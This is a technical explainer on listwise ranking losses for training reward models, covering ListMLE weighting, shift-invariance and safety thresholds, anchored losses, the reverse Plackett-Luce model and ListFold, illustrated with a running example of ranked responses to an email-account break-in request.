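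Their remedy, position-aware ListMLE (or p-ListMLE), does change the gradients. The ideal version would learn in strict sequence: find the scoring functions that are best at stage 1, choose among those the ones that are best at stage 2, and so on. That is hard to compute, so they used a weighted sum instead, in which the weight α(i) falls from each stage to the next:

$$L_p=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha(i)\left[\log\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{s_j}-s_i\right]$$

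They proved, under a condition on how the labels vary, that this loss is consistent with a weighted count of misordered pairs, and that one choice of weights makes the count equivalent to a version of NDCG. They therefore used α(i) = 2^(K−i) − 1 in their experiments.

For five documents, the weights are 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0. They don't fix the example that motivated p-ListMLE, because f₁ still has a lower weighted loss (27.83) than f₂ (29.18). The paper gives a sufficient condition on the weights for reversing this order, but these weights don't meet it. Raising the first weight from 15 to 22 would be enough.

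The experiments used two collections of search queries, averaging about 700 and 1,000 ranked documents per query. On lists this long, the weights roughly halve at each stage, so the tenth stage counts about 1/500 as much as the first. Compared with ListMLE, the new loss improved NDCG over the top ten results by 0.95% on one collection and 0.54% on the other. These gains are modest for such a large change in weights, even though NDCG emphasises the top ranks.

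For four responses, the same formula gives weights of 7, 3, 1 and 0. In the email example, these weights reverse the order of the swap penalties.

| Responses with swapped scores | Increase in ListMLE | Increase in p-ListMLE |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.76 | 6.29 |
| B and C | 0.81 | 2.81 |
| C and D | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two columns are on different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. p-ListMLE penalises ranking a curt refusal above a helpful one more than twice as heavily as ranking advice on stealing passwords above a refusal.

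Later papers also give more weight to the top of the ranking. *Listwise Generative Retrieval Models via a Sequential Learning Process* (2024) repeats the claim that ListMLE ignores position and adopts the weighted version. *Relative Depth Estimation as a Ranking Problem* (2020), which ranks points in an image by depth, multiplies each stage by one factor that grows with the item's true score and another that shrinks further down the ranking. *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (2020) works through groups of equally rated documents and gives the highest-rated groups more weight. These weightings make sense for search results, but using one in a reward model would weaken the stages that separate harmful responses from one another and, in the email example, from the refusals.

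### Where the push stops mattering

If judges follow the Plackett-Luce model, the average ListMLE gradient at the true scores is zero for every response, so a strong push at the bottom doesn't make bad responses score lower than they should. For example, with true scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the lowest-scoring response, D, comes last in 70% of rankings, and the loss then pushes its score down. In the other 30%, the loss pushes its score up, and the two effects cancel exactly when averaged over all rankings.

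With plenty of data from judges who follow the Plackett-Luce model, therefore, the uneven pushes do not affect where the scores end up. They can matter when training stops early, when the network cannot fit every ranking, or when the judges depart from the model, as in the earlier example in which 20% of judges rewarded compliance.

The push also depends on how low the worst response already scores. In the next table, A, B and C stay at 3, 2 and 1 while D's score varies.

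| Score of D | Downward push on D |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.39 |
| −2 | 0.07 |
| −5 | 0.003 |

When D's score is −5, the model already gives C a 99.8% chance of beating D. Lowering D's score further would hardly make the judge's ranking more probable, so the loss almost stops pushing it down. A developer might still want D to score lower because it is far more harmful than C, but the ranking only records that D came last.

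As D's score falls, the downward push shifts to C, the next response up. When D's score drops from 0 to −5, the push on C rises from 0.06 to 0.36, because C is now effectively last in a list of three. This is useful in the email example because C is harmful too. If the third response were another refusal, the loss would push it down just as hard.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so the push on D would still be 0.003 if A, B, C and D scored 103, 102, 101 and 95, even though 95 would pass almost any fixed cut-off.

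## What does shift-invariance leave undetermined about harmful responses?

A ranking shows how the responses to one prompt compare, but not whether any of them is acceptable. ListMLE therefore constrains only the differences between a prompt's scores, not their overall level. A reward model can fit every ranking in its training data and still score a harmful response to one prompt above an acceptable response to another. This is harmless when developers only compare responses to the same prompt, but it can make a fixed safety threshold fail.

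The worked examples below, and the derivation of an anchored loss at the end, are original calculations and not experimental results.

### Why the constant cancels

Suppose a reward model adds a constant c(x), which may depend on the prompt x, to the score of every response. The contribution of stage i to the loss becomes

$$\log\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{s_j+c(x)}-\bigl(s_i+c(x)\bigr)=c(x)+\log\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{s_j}-s_i-c(x)$$

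$$=\log\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{s_j}-s_i$$

Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the Plackett-Luce loss. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt because no stage compares responses to different prompts. Rafailov and colleagues call this a well-known under-specification of Plackett-Luce models, and treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. The all-pairs loss, the reverse Plackett-Luce model and ListFold have the same property because they also depend only on differences between scores.

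*Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) expresses the same fact in terms of worths. Multiplying every worth by a positive constant changes no probability, so a model of K items has only K−1 degrees of freedom. If a dataset has 1,000 prompts with four responses each, the network produces 4,000 scores. The rankings contain information about 3,000 gaps between scores, but none about the remaining 1,000 numbers, which are the overall levels of the scores for each prompt.

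### Longer rankings do not add a zero point

The Plackett-Luce model is invariant to additive constants, as *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) correctly states, so training with its likelihood determines only differences in reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says correctly that pairwise models learn only these differences, but wrongly claims that listwise models learn an absolute reward scale. The guide trains its listwise model with the Plackett-Luce likelihood, and its sample code subtracts the log of the total worth from the chosen response's score at every stage, so any constant added to all the scores cancels. A ranking of nine responses fixes eight differences in reward, compared with one for a pair, but it still doesn't fix the absolute level.

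Rankings determine the size of the gaps between scores, since doubling all the scores changes the loss, but the same is true of the Bradley-Terry model. Longer rankings can help a developer estimate the gaps more precisely, which is all that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) claims when it says the Plackett-Luce model captures relative margins.

Shift-invariance also limits what the usual tests can detect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, proves the property for the Bradley-Terry model and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. It recommends checking held-out pairwise accuracy, calibration and downstream behaviour instead. But c(x) doesn't affect pairwise accuracy, so a reward model could score 100% on it and still have arbitrary levels.

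### Where the level makes no difference

Best-of-n selection is the simplest case. Adding 5 to the score of every candidate response to a prompt leaves the same candidate on top.

The constant also cancels in the best policy for the reinforcement-learning objective with a drift penalty. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies every term e^(r/β) and the normalising constant Z(x) by the same factor, e^(c(x)/β). Rafailov and colleagues prove this, but they also point out that the constant can affect how smoothly training reaches that policy. Without a baseline to subtract, the policy's gradient can vary widely from sample to sample. Earlier developers dealt with this by subtracting the reward of a human-written response.

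Direct preference optimisation sets one level for each prompt, because the policy's probabilities have to add up to one. The implicit reward is zero for a response that the policy and the reference model are equally likely to write, whether or not that response is harmful. Suppose the reference model gives four harmful responses a probability of 25% each, β is 1, and the rewards are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The implicit rewards of the best policy are then 0.95, −0.05, −1.05 and −2.05, so the least harmful response gets a positive reward.

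Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, removes the level explicitly. The policy writes G responses to a prompt, and the algorithm converts their rewards into advantages, which determine whether each response becomes more or less likely:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the G rewards. Adding a constant to every reward shifts r_i and μ equally and does not change σ.

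A small change to this formula makes the advantages depend on the constant again. The agentic AI guide also describes CISPO, a related algorithm that takes the mean and standard deviation over the whole training batch, which covers many prompts. Suppose a batch contains four acceptable responses to one prompt, scored 2, 1, 0 and −1, and four harmful responses to another, scored 5, 4, 3 and 2. The batch mean is 2, so none of the harmful responses has a negative advantage and none of the acceptable ones has a positive advantage.

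Over many samples, most of this error averages out. The policy can't make every response to a prompt more likely at once, so a bonus that all of them share has no average effect on an unclipped policy gradient. The bonus still adds noise, and these algorithms clip large updates, so the cancellation is not exact.

### Where it decides what passes

For safety, shift-invariance matters most when scores are compared with a threshold. For example, suppose two prompts have four ranked responses each. One user asks how to recover their own email account, and all four responses are acceptable but vary in quality. Another asks how to get into an ex-partner's account, and all four are harmful to different degrees. The following scores fit the two rankings equally well.

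| Responses | Scores, best to worst | ListMLE loss | Responses that pass a threshold of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| All acceptable | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 1.161 | 3 |
| All harmful | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 1.161 | 3 |
| All harmful, lowered by 3 | −1, −2, −3, −4 | 1.161 | 0 |

With the scores in the first two rows, a filter that discards everything below zero passes three harmful responses and rejects an acceptable one. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold treats the two lists identically. If the harmful list had the scores in the last row, the filter would block all four harmful responses but still reject one acceptable response. However, the ListMLE loss is no lower for those scores, so training doesn't favour them.

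*Llama 2* (2023) uses such a threshold. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety on pairs of responses. During reinforcement learning, the policy received the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise it received the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below this threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored below it. An unsafe response to an untagged prompt could therefore earn a reward for being helpful if its safety score was above 0.15.

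When a developer compares two policies by their average scores, one can also look better simply because it was tested on prompts with higher levels. If both policies are tested on the same prompts, the levels add the same amount to each average and cancel in the comparison.

A limit on expected harm also applies to an average. Suppose a developer uses a cost model to score harmfulness and requires a policy's average cost to be at most zero. A policy with an average of 0.5 breaks the rule. Subtracting 1 from every cost doesn't change the likelihood of any ranking, but it lowers the average to −0.5, so the same policy complies.

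### Shared weights can supply some common scale

A trained network may not behave as the loss permits in these examples, because it uses the same weights for every prompt. Suppose one feature in its last layer detects step-by-step instructions for a crime. Training with ListMLE on lists that mix such instructions with refusals gives this feature a negative weight. That weight also lowers the scores in a list where every response contains such instructions, even though the loss on that list alone would not require it.

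A feature's weight can be learned from a ranking only if the responses in the list differ in that feature. If they all share it to the same degree, it adds the same constant to every score, which doesn't affect the likelihood. Features that depend only on the prompt never differ within a list, so their weights stay at their starting values if only the last layer is trained.

Llama 2's reward models had some common scale. When Meta asked three people to rate each response on a seven-point scale, the average reward score rose with the rating. Meta concluded that the score was usable for single responses, even though the models were trained on pairwise comparisons.

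Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much useful information the levels contain. They scored responses to many prompts with six open reward models, kept the top 30% of the whole pool, and looked up people's helpfulness ratings for those responses on a scale from 0 to 4. They then removed most of the level information by subtracting from each score the average score of 12 other responses that two language models had written to the same prompt. This doesn't change the order within each prompt.

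On HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, selecting responses by their original scores gave sets with an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. Subtracting each prompt's average score before selecting lowered the average rating for all six reward models. The drop was 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three models trained on pairwise preferences and 0.07 to 0.15 for the three trained on ratings. So the prompt averages were informative even in the pairwise models, whose training loss does not determine them.

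Relying on this for safety would be risky because the experiment measured helpfulness, and a reward model could have sensible levels for ordinary questions but not for rare harmful requests. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also found that training the levels deliberately helps. They trained small reward models on rated responses with three versions of the same loss. One matched each prompt's average score to its average rating, another used averages shuffled between prompts, and the last ignored averages.

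At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with the correct averages selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than the model that ignored averages, and 0.11 points higher than the one with shuffled averages. However, the model that ignored averages was slightly better at ordering responses within a prompt (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3% for the model with the correct averages), so a developer who chose between these two on pairwise accuracy would pick the worse filter.

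### Adding a harmful-or-not label

The most direct remedy is to tell the reward model which responses are harmful. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, did this with a separate cost model, in which a higher number means more harm. Crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They also compared pairs of responses for harmlessness, and separately for helpfulness. Write C for the cost, y_w for the more harmful response in a pair and y_l for the less harmful one. The label s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The training loss is

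$$L_C=-E\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\bigr)\bigr]-E\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(s_w\,C(y_w)\bigr)+\log\sigma\bigl(s_l\,C(y_l)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The first expectation is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the costs. The second depends on each cost by itself and is small when harmful responses have positive costs and harmless ones have negative costs. Dai and colleagues interpret it as further comparisons between each real response and a virtual response on the boundary, with a cost of zero.

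In the all-harmful list above, reversing the signs of the scores gives costs of −2, −1, 0 and 1. The label terms for these four responses add up to 4.45. Raising every cost by 3 leaves the comparisons unchanged but reduces that total to 0.51, so training now pushes all four costs towards positive values.

Dai and colleagues trained a policy to maximise helpfulness while keeping its average cost below a limit. They multiplied the cost by a weight λ, which rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Adding a constant to the cost would not change the best policy if λ were fixed, but it matters here because it shifts the average cost relative to the limit, which determines whether λ rises or falls. They also tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and the moderate ones also did worse than the adjustable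 weight.

Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.45%. This drop can't all be attributed to the label terms, since each round also used new data, and from the second round on the researchers added prompts that people had written to provoke harmful responses. But in the same study, using only a safety classifier's output as the cost reduced harm much less, which suggests that labels and rankings both contribute.

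The cost model put 95.6% of test responses on the correct side of zero in the first round and about 85% in the next two. A limit on average cost can also be met when some responses are harmful. For example, two responses with costs of −3 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.33, which satisfies a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to keep every response's cost below zero, but they limited the average instead because the stricter rule is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning.

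Later work has concentrated on enforcing the limit:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the separate cost model but criticises Safe RLHF for offering no guarantee about how likely the trained policy is to meet its limit.
- *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does without a fitted reward model and proves that its algorithms converge.
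- *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy that runs during training to respect the limits, including those that run only to collect feedback.

Whichever algorithm enforces it, a limit on harm only has meaning if something fixes the zero point.

Meta tested the effect of label information more directly by adding a loss term that trained Llama 2's safety reward model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. Accuracy on pairs rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe responses that scored below the midpoint of the scale rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Meta did not report how many safe responses fell below the midpoint, so a general drop in scores could explain part of the gain. Even so, the result shows how much better or worse a threshold can perform while ranking accuracy stays almost the same.

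### Centring the scores

Another way to fix the level is to add a penalty on the average score of each list:

$$L_{\text{centred}}=L+\eta\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_j\right)^2$$

where η sets the strength of the penalty. If the network can set each score freely, this doesn't affect the gaps, because shifting a list until its average is zero removes the penalty without changing L.

The penalty keeps scores from drifting to inconvenient values, but it makes the safety problem worse. It pushes the all-acceptable list and the all-harmful list towards the same scores of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and so discourages any useful common scale that the network would have learned from mixed lists. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiment suggests the same, although they subtracted averages after training rather than using a penalty. A gentler version penalises only the average over the whole dataset.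 This removes one arbitrary constant and preserves the differences between prompts, but it still doesn't put zero at the boundary between acceptable and harmful responses.

### A virtual response with a score of zero

Dai and colleagues' virtual boundary response can also take a place in a ranking. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar anchor for a different purpose, which is to learn how strongly people prefer one response to another from indirect signals, such as how quickly they decide. The method ranks comparisons rather than individual responses, from the strongest preference to the weakest, and scores each one as the winner's score minus the loser's. It then adds a virtual item with a fixed score of zero at the bottom of the ranking and applies the Plackett-Luce loss.

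Without the anchor, a model could order the comparisons correctly by strength while predicting the wrong winner in every one. For example, score differences of −0.5, −1.0 and −1.5 are in the same order as 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. The anchor penalises negative differences, which correspond to wrong predictions. With only one comparison, the method reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss, since the probability that the comparison ranks above the anchor is e^d/(e^d + 1), where d is the score difference.

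ResponseRank's anchor determines which response wins each comparison but not whether either is acceptable, because adding a constant to both rewards leaves their difference unchanged. To set a threshold for acceptability, the anchor has to be ranked alongside the responses.

Suppose a judge ranks K responses and marks the first m as acceptable and the rest as harmful. Insert an anchor with a score of zero, and therefore a worth of 1, between the two groups. The Plackett-Luce loss for the extended list is

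$$\begin{aligned}L_{\text{anchor}}={}&\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\log\left(1+\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{s_j}\right)-s_i\right]\\&+\log\left(1+\sum_{j=m+1}^{K}e^{s_j}\right)\\&+\sum_{i=m+1}^{K-1}\left[\log\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{s_j}-s_i\right]\end{aligned}$$

The first line covers the acceptable responses, which now have to beat the anchor as well as one another. The last line is the usual loss for the order of the harmful responses. The middle line is an extra stage, at which the judge chooses the anchor over every harmful response. Its gradient for harmful response j is

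$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_{k=m+1}^{K}e^{s_k}}$$

This is always positive, so the extra stage pushes every harmful score down, even after the score has fallen below zero. In the email example, the anchor goes between B, the one-sentence refusal, and C, the general description of password theft.

| Response | Score | Gradient, ListMLE | Gradient with the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −0.36 | −0.38 |
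| B | 2 | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| C | 1 | +0.06 | +0.62 |
| D | 0 | +0.39 | +0.59 |

The anchored loss lowers C's score ten times as strongly as plain ListMLE does. Plain ListMLE barely lowers it because C ranks above D, but the anchored loss also acts on C's score for being above zero when it should be below. The gradients also no longer add up to zero, so the loss now depends on the overall level of the scores. If the gaps stay at 1, the loss is lowest at scores of 1.43, 0.43, −0.57 and −1.57, which puts zero between B and C.

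The anchor also separates the two lists that ListMLE treats the same, because the anchor comes last in an all-acceptable list and first in an all-harmful one.

| Responses | Scores | ListMLE loss | Loss with the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All acceptable | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 1.16 | 3.33 |
| All acceptable, raised by 3 | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| All harmful | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 1.16 | 3.68 |
| All harmful, lowered by 3 | −1, −2, −3, −4 | 1.16 | 1.61 |

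With a single harmful response, the extra stage is identical to Dai and colleagues' label term, apart from the reversed sign of the score. With several, it is weaker because it divides a total push of less than 1 among them, with most going to the highest-scoring one, whereas the label terms push each response separately. At the scores in the email example, the extra stage pushes C and D down by 0.58 and 0.21, while separate label terms would push them down by 0.73 and 0.50. A developer who worries most about the harmful response closest to passing the filter might prefer the extra stage, but one who wants every harmful response well below zero would do better with separate labels.

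Both methods depend on the judge's label for each response. If a label is wrong, the loss pushes that response's score to the wrong side of zero. Judges also need to apply the same standard to every prompt, or zero will mean different things in different lists. If a judge can rank the responses but can't say where harm begins, the developer can leave out the anchor and use plain ListMLE for that list.

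An anchor also has no effect on GRPO's advantages, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average. If a policy writes four harmful responses with anchored scores of −1, −2, −3 and −4, GRPO gives them advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and makes the first two more likely. The scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 would produce the same advantages. To benefit from the anchor, the developer has to either use the scores before the subtraction, for example by discarding every response below zero, or make sure the group includes a refusal.

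## How do losses that start from the bottom, or weight both ends, behave?

A developer who wants a reward model to be stricter about harmful responses could build the ranking from the worst response upwards, put heavier weights on the late stages of ListMLE, or use ListFold, which works inward from both ends. Building from the worst response upwards seems to emphasise the bottom, but this shifts the emphasis to the top and weakens the penalty for scoring a harmful response highly. Heavier late-stage weights strengthen that penalty, but at first they also raise the score of the second-worst response, which may be harmful too. ListFold treats the two ends equally and, in a list of four, is strictest about the middle.

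The reverse model comes from research on search engines, and ListFold comes from stock picking, so the published results don't involve harmful responses. All the figures in the email example and in the comparison tables at the end are original calculations from the formulas.

### Heavier weights on the late stages

The simplest change is to give the ListMLE stages weights that rise from one stage to the next, whereas position-aware ListMLE uses weights that fall. Tran, Phung and Venkatesh (2014), in *Learning Rank Functionals*, also weighted the stages for search results, but tested only equal weights and weights that favour good documents or high ranks.

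Suppose the weights are 1, 2 and 3, and an untrained reward model gives all four email responses the same score. The table shows what each stage adds to the gradient. As before, a positive gradient means the loss pushes the score down.

| Response | Stage 1 | Stage 2, doubled | Stage 3, tripled | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.75 | | | −0.75 |
| B | +0.25 | −1.33 | | −1.08 |
| C | +0.25 | +0.67 | −1.50 | −0.58 |
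| D | +0.25 | +0.67 | +1.50 | +2.42 |

The downward push on D, the step-by-step instructions, more than doubles from its ListMLE value of 1.08. But the loss now pushes up C, which describes how people trick others out of passwords, whereas plain ListMLE pushes C down slightly. The push on C is upward because the judge prefers C to D at stage 3, which has the largest weight.

The loss pushes C's score up until D's score is well below it. When A, B, C and D have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the gradient for C is still −0.23. If the scores of A, B and C stay fixed, the push on C reverses when D's score falls to about −0.4.

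With plenty of data from judges who follow the best-first Plackett-Luce model, the weights don't affect the final scores. At the true scores, the average gradient is zero at each stage separately, so multiplying a stage by 2 or 3 leaves it at zero. But the weights make the estimates less precise. If all four true scores are equal, training with weights of 1, 2 and 3 takes 18% more rankings than plain ListMLE to reach the same precision, a larger loss than the 6% from using all pairs.

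### Eliminating the worst response first

For the reverse Plackett-Luce model, Tran and colleagues set the probability of eliminating a response in proportion to e raised to minus its score:

$$P(1\succ 2\succ\dots\succ K)=\prod_{i=2}^{K}\frac{e^{-s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i}e^{-s_j}}$$

The training loss is the negative logarithm:

$$L_{\text{rev}}=\sum_{i=2}^{K}\left[s_i+\log\sum_{j=1}^{i}e^{-s_j}\right]$$

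The loss that starts from the bottom is ListMLE applied to the reversed list, with the sign of every score flipped. In the email example, the judge eliminates D first with probability 0.644, then C with probability 0.665, then B with probability 0.731.

D now takes part only in the first elimination, while A takes part in all three. The gradient shows what this means for a harmful response:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{rev}}}{\partial s_j}=\mathbf{1}[j>1]-\sum_{i=\max(j,2)}^{K}\frac{e^{-s_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{i}e^{-s_k}}$$

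Under the reverse loss, the first term is at most 1 and the rest can only reduce it, so the downward push on any response stays below 1, however much the model over-scores it. Under ListMLE, the push on the last-ranked response can approach K−1. For example, if the reward model scores A, B, C and D at 2, 1, 0 and 3, and D is ranked last, the downward push on D is 2.44 under ListMLE and 0.97 under the reverse loss.

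The two models also give this mistake different probabilities. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the top-scoring response comes last 0.6% of the time under the best-first model and 3.2% of the time under the reverse model. A ranking that puts that response last is therefore much stronger evidence against the scores under the best-first model.

Starting from the worst response thus moves the emphasis to the top of the ranking, which is what Tran and colleagues wanted for search. They pointed out that only the best items remain near the end of the process. They tested the model on data from a Yahoo ranking competition, with up to 18,425 training queries and 1,520 test queries. The table gives the expected reciprocal rank (ERR), which depends mostly on the first few results, and NDCG for the top five.

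| Training data and scoring function | ERR, best-first | ERR, reverse | NDCG, best-first | NDCG, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small set, linear | 0.489 | 0.497 | 0.652 | 0.664 |
| Full set, linear | 0.495 | 0.503 | 0.671 | 0.680 |
| Full set, decision trees | 0.497 | 0.506 | 0.673 | 0.681 |
| Full set, neural network | 0.501 | 0.509 | 0.688 | 0.697 |

The gains are small but consistent. In the full-set linear test, the reverse model's ERR is 1.6% higher, slightly more than the spread among the top 20 of over 1,500 teams in the competition.

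The 2014 study combined both models with several weightings, so its results help explain where the gain comes from. These are the ERR scores of linear scoring functions on the small Yahoo set.

| Weight on each item's stage | Best-first | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.4845 | 0.4980 |
| 1/log(1 + rank) | 0.4977 | 0.4998 |
| 1/rank | 0.5017 | 0.4989 |

With equal weights, the reverse model does much better than the best-first model. When the best-first model weights the top more heavily, the gap nearly closes or reverses. This suggests that the reverse model does well in search because it emphasises the top, and that a developer can get the same benefit by reweighting ListMLE. At equal scores, the reverse loss has its largest gradient on the best response, which doesn't support the explanation Tran and colleagues suggested in the 2014 paper, that the reverse model probably puts more emphasis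 on removing bad items.

### Why the two directions disagree

Psychologists call a ranking model reversible if it gives each ranking the same probability whether the judge ranks from best to worst or from worst to best. The Plackett-Luce model is not reversible for three or more items unless the judge is indifferent between all of them. Luce obtained the original results in 1959, and Block and Marschak extended them in 1960. Reversibility seems natural to expect of a ranking model. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, gives the example of ranking three tones by loudness, where the direction of the instructions should hardly matter.

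Yellott's proof for three responses is short. Let their worths be v₁, v₂ and v₃. If the two directions agree on pairs, each response's worth in the elimination process has to be the reciprocal of its ordinary worth. Setting the two probabilities of the ranking 1, 2, 3 equal gives

$$\frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2+v_3}\cdot\frac{v_2}{v_2+v_3}=\frac{1/v_3}{1/v_1+1/v_2+1/v_3}\cdot\frac{1/v_2}{1/v_1+1/v_2}$$

which simplifies to v₂² = v₁v₃. In terms of scores, the middle response has to lie exactly halfway between the other two. The same condition must hold for the other rankings, which put the other responses in the middle. Each score would then be the average of the other two, so all three are equal.

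This also explains why both models give the ranking A, B, C, D the same probability, 0.313, in the email example. They match because the scores are evenly spaced. The models give other rankings different probabilities, so the probability that D comes last differs between them.

In *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, de Palma and Kilani (2023) prove a stronger version of the impossibility result, building on the formal study of best and worst choices together that Tony Marley began in 1968. They assume only that some probability distribution over rankings exists, not that a judge builds a ranking through a series of independent choices. If the best choices from every subset follow Luce's axiom and the worst choices follow its mirror image, all responses must still be equally likely to be best, and equally likely to be worst.

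Yellott traces the problem to the skew of the Gumbel distribution. He proves that, for the usual noise distributions, a ranking model based on independent noise is reversible for three or more items only if the noise is symmetric. Normally distributed noise is symmetric, so a developer could use it to build a full-ranking model without a built-in difference between the ends, but the ranking probabilities would no longer have a simple formula.

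In a computer search over three-item rankings, Yellott found that irreversibility never made the two probabilities of a ranking differ by more than 0.05, which he considered practically impossible to detect in an experiment. But a log-likelihood loss depends on the ratio between probabilities. Probabilities of 3.2% and 0.6% differ by under three percentage points, but the first is about five times the second, which is why the two losses penalise the same mistake so differently.

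The choice of direction has a smaller effect on the final scores. Suppose judges follow the best-first model with true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a developer fits the reverse model to unlimited rankings from them. The fitted scores are 1.89, 1.00 and 0. The gap at the top shrinks by about a tenth and the gap at the bottom hardly changes, so for these judges direction matters mainly during training.

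*Choosing to Rank* (2018) argues that no elimination process can reproduce a best-first Plackett-Luce distribution over four or more items of unequal worth. This claim is too strong, because the proof treats a joint probability as a conditional one. The best-first model gives the probability that each remaining response comes last, and eliminating responses with those probabilities reproduces the model's distribution from the bottom up. However, these elimination probabilities are not a softmax of the negated scores.

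The paper also compares how well the two directions predict real rankings. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood on held-out rankings, so lower is better.

| Rankings | Best-first | Worst-first |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 complete rankings of ten kinds of sushi | 14.24 | 14.13 |
| Ten smaller sets of complete rankings | 5.52 | 5.59 |
| Votes, Dublin North | 8.36 | 8.69 |
| Votes, Dublin West | 6.36 | 6.60 |
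| Votes, Meath | 8.46 | 8.71 |
| Stock-car races | 113.0 | 119.0 |
| Search results | 12.2 | 12.8 |

The best-first model does better on most of these election datasets, but many voters ranked only their first few candidates, so the votes contain little information about the bottom. Reward models usually learn from complete rankings, and the evidence from those is mixed. The worst-first model predicts the sushi rankings better by 0.11, with standard errors of about 0.02, but the difference on the smaller sets is within the margin of error.

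A developer can run the same test on held-out rankings from their own judges, or fit a more flexible model. Mollica and Tardella (2018), in *Algorithms and diagnostics for the analysis of preference rankings*, estimate an extended Plackett-Luce model that treats the order in which judges fill the ranks as another parameter, so the fitted process can start at the top, at the bottom or somewhere else.

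### ListFold removes a pair at each stage

Zhang, Wu and Chen designed ListFold for investors who buy the stocks at the top of a ranking and bet against those at the bottom (*Constructing long-short stock portfolio with a new listwise learn-to-rank algorithm*, 2020). A mistake at either end costs these investors money.

At each stage, ListFold takes the best and worst remaining items together. For an even number of responses, K = 2n, the probability of a ranking is

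$$P(1\succ 2\succ\dots\succ K)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\psi(s_i-s_{K+1-i})}{\sum_{i\le u\ne v\le K+1-i}\psi(s_u-s_v)}$$

The function ψ turns a score difference into a positive number, and the sum covers every ordered pair of remaining responses. In the email example, stage 1 compares the pair (A, D) with all 12 ordered pairs. Stage 2 compares (B, C) with (C, B). The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability. Lists with an odd number of responses need an extra rule for the middle response.

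The exponential version uses ψ(z) = e^z and can be explained with two judges, adapting an illustration by Zhang and colleagues. One judge picks the best remaining response using a softmax over the scores, and the other independently picks the worst using a softmax over the negated scores. If they pick the same response, both choose again. In the email example, they pick A as best and D as worst with probability 0.452, then put B above C with probability 0.881, so the full ranking has a probability of 0.398.

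Choice researchers already used the formula for one such stage, known as the maxdiff model. Marley, Flynn and Louviere describe it in *Probabilistic Models of Set-Dependent and Attribute-Level Best-Worst Choice* (2008) for surveys that ask people to name the best and worst options in a set. In one of their examples, 60 patients named the best and worst features of 16 possible dermatology appointments. *Models of best-worst choice and ranking among multiattribute options (profiles)* (2011) extends the approach to rankings built by repeated best or worst choices and tests two such models on preferences between mobile phones.

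Zhang and colleagues present shift-invariance as an advantage of ListFold, because ListMLE is shift-invariant only if an item's worth is e raised to its score. Reward models already define worth this way, so they gain no shift-invariance from ListFold, and a safety threshold would still need an anchor.

### The sigmoid version uses only some of the pairs

The other version of ListFold uses the logistic function, ψ(z) = σ(z). Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, each pair of remaining responses adds exactly 1 to the denominator, whatever the scores are. The denominator is therefore just the number of pairs, and the loss becomes

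$$L_{\text{sigmoid}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_{K+1-i})}\right)+\text{constant}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss on the best and worst responses, plus the same loss on the second-best and second-worst, and so on inward. For the email example, it keeps the pairs (A, D) and (B, C) from the all-pairs loss and drops the other four.

The model describes an odd way of judging. At each stage, the judge picks two of the remaining responses at random, compares them, and puts the winner in the highest open place and the loser in the lowest. The scores affect which response wins but not which two are picked, so being ranked last is evidence only that a response lost one comparison.

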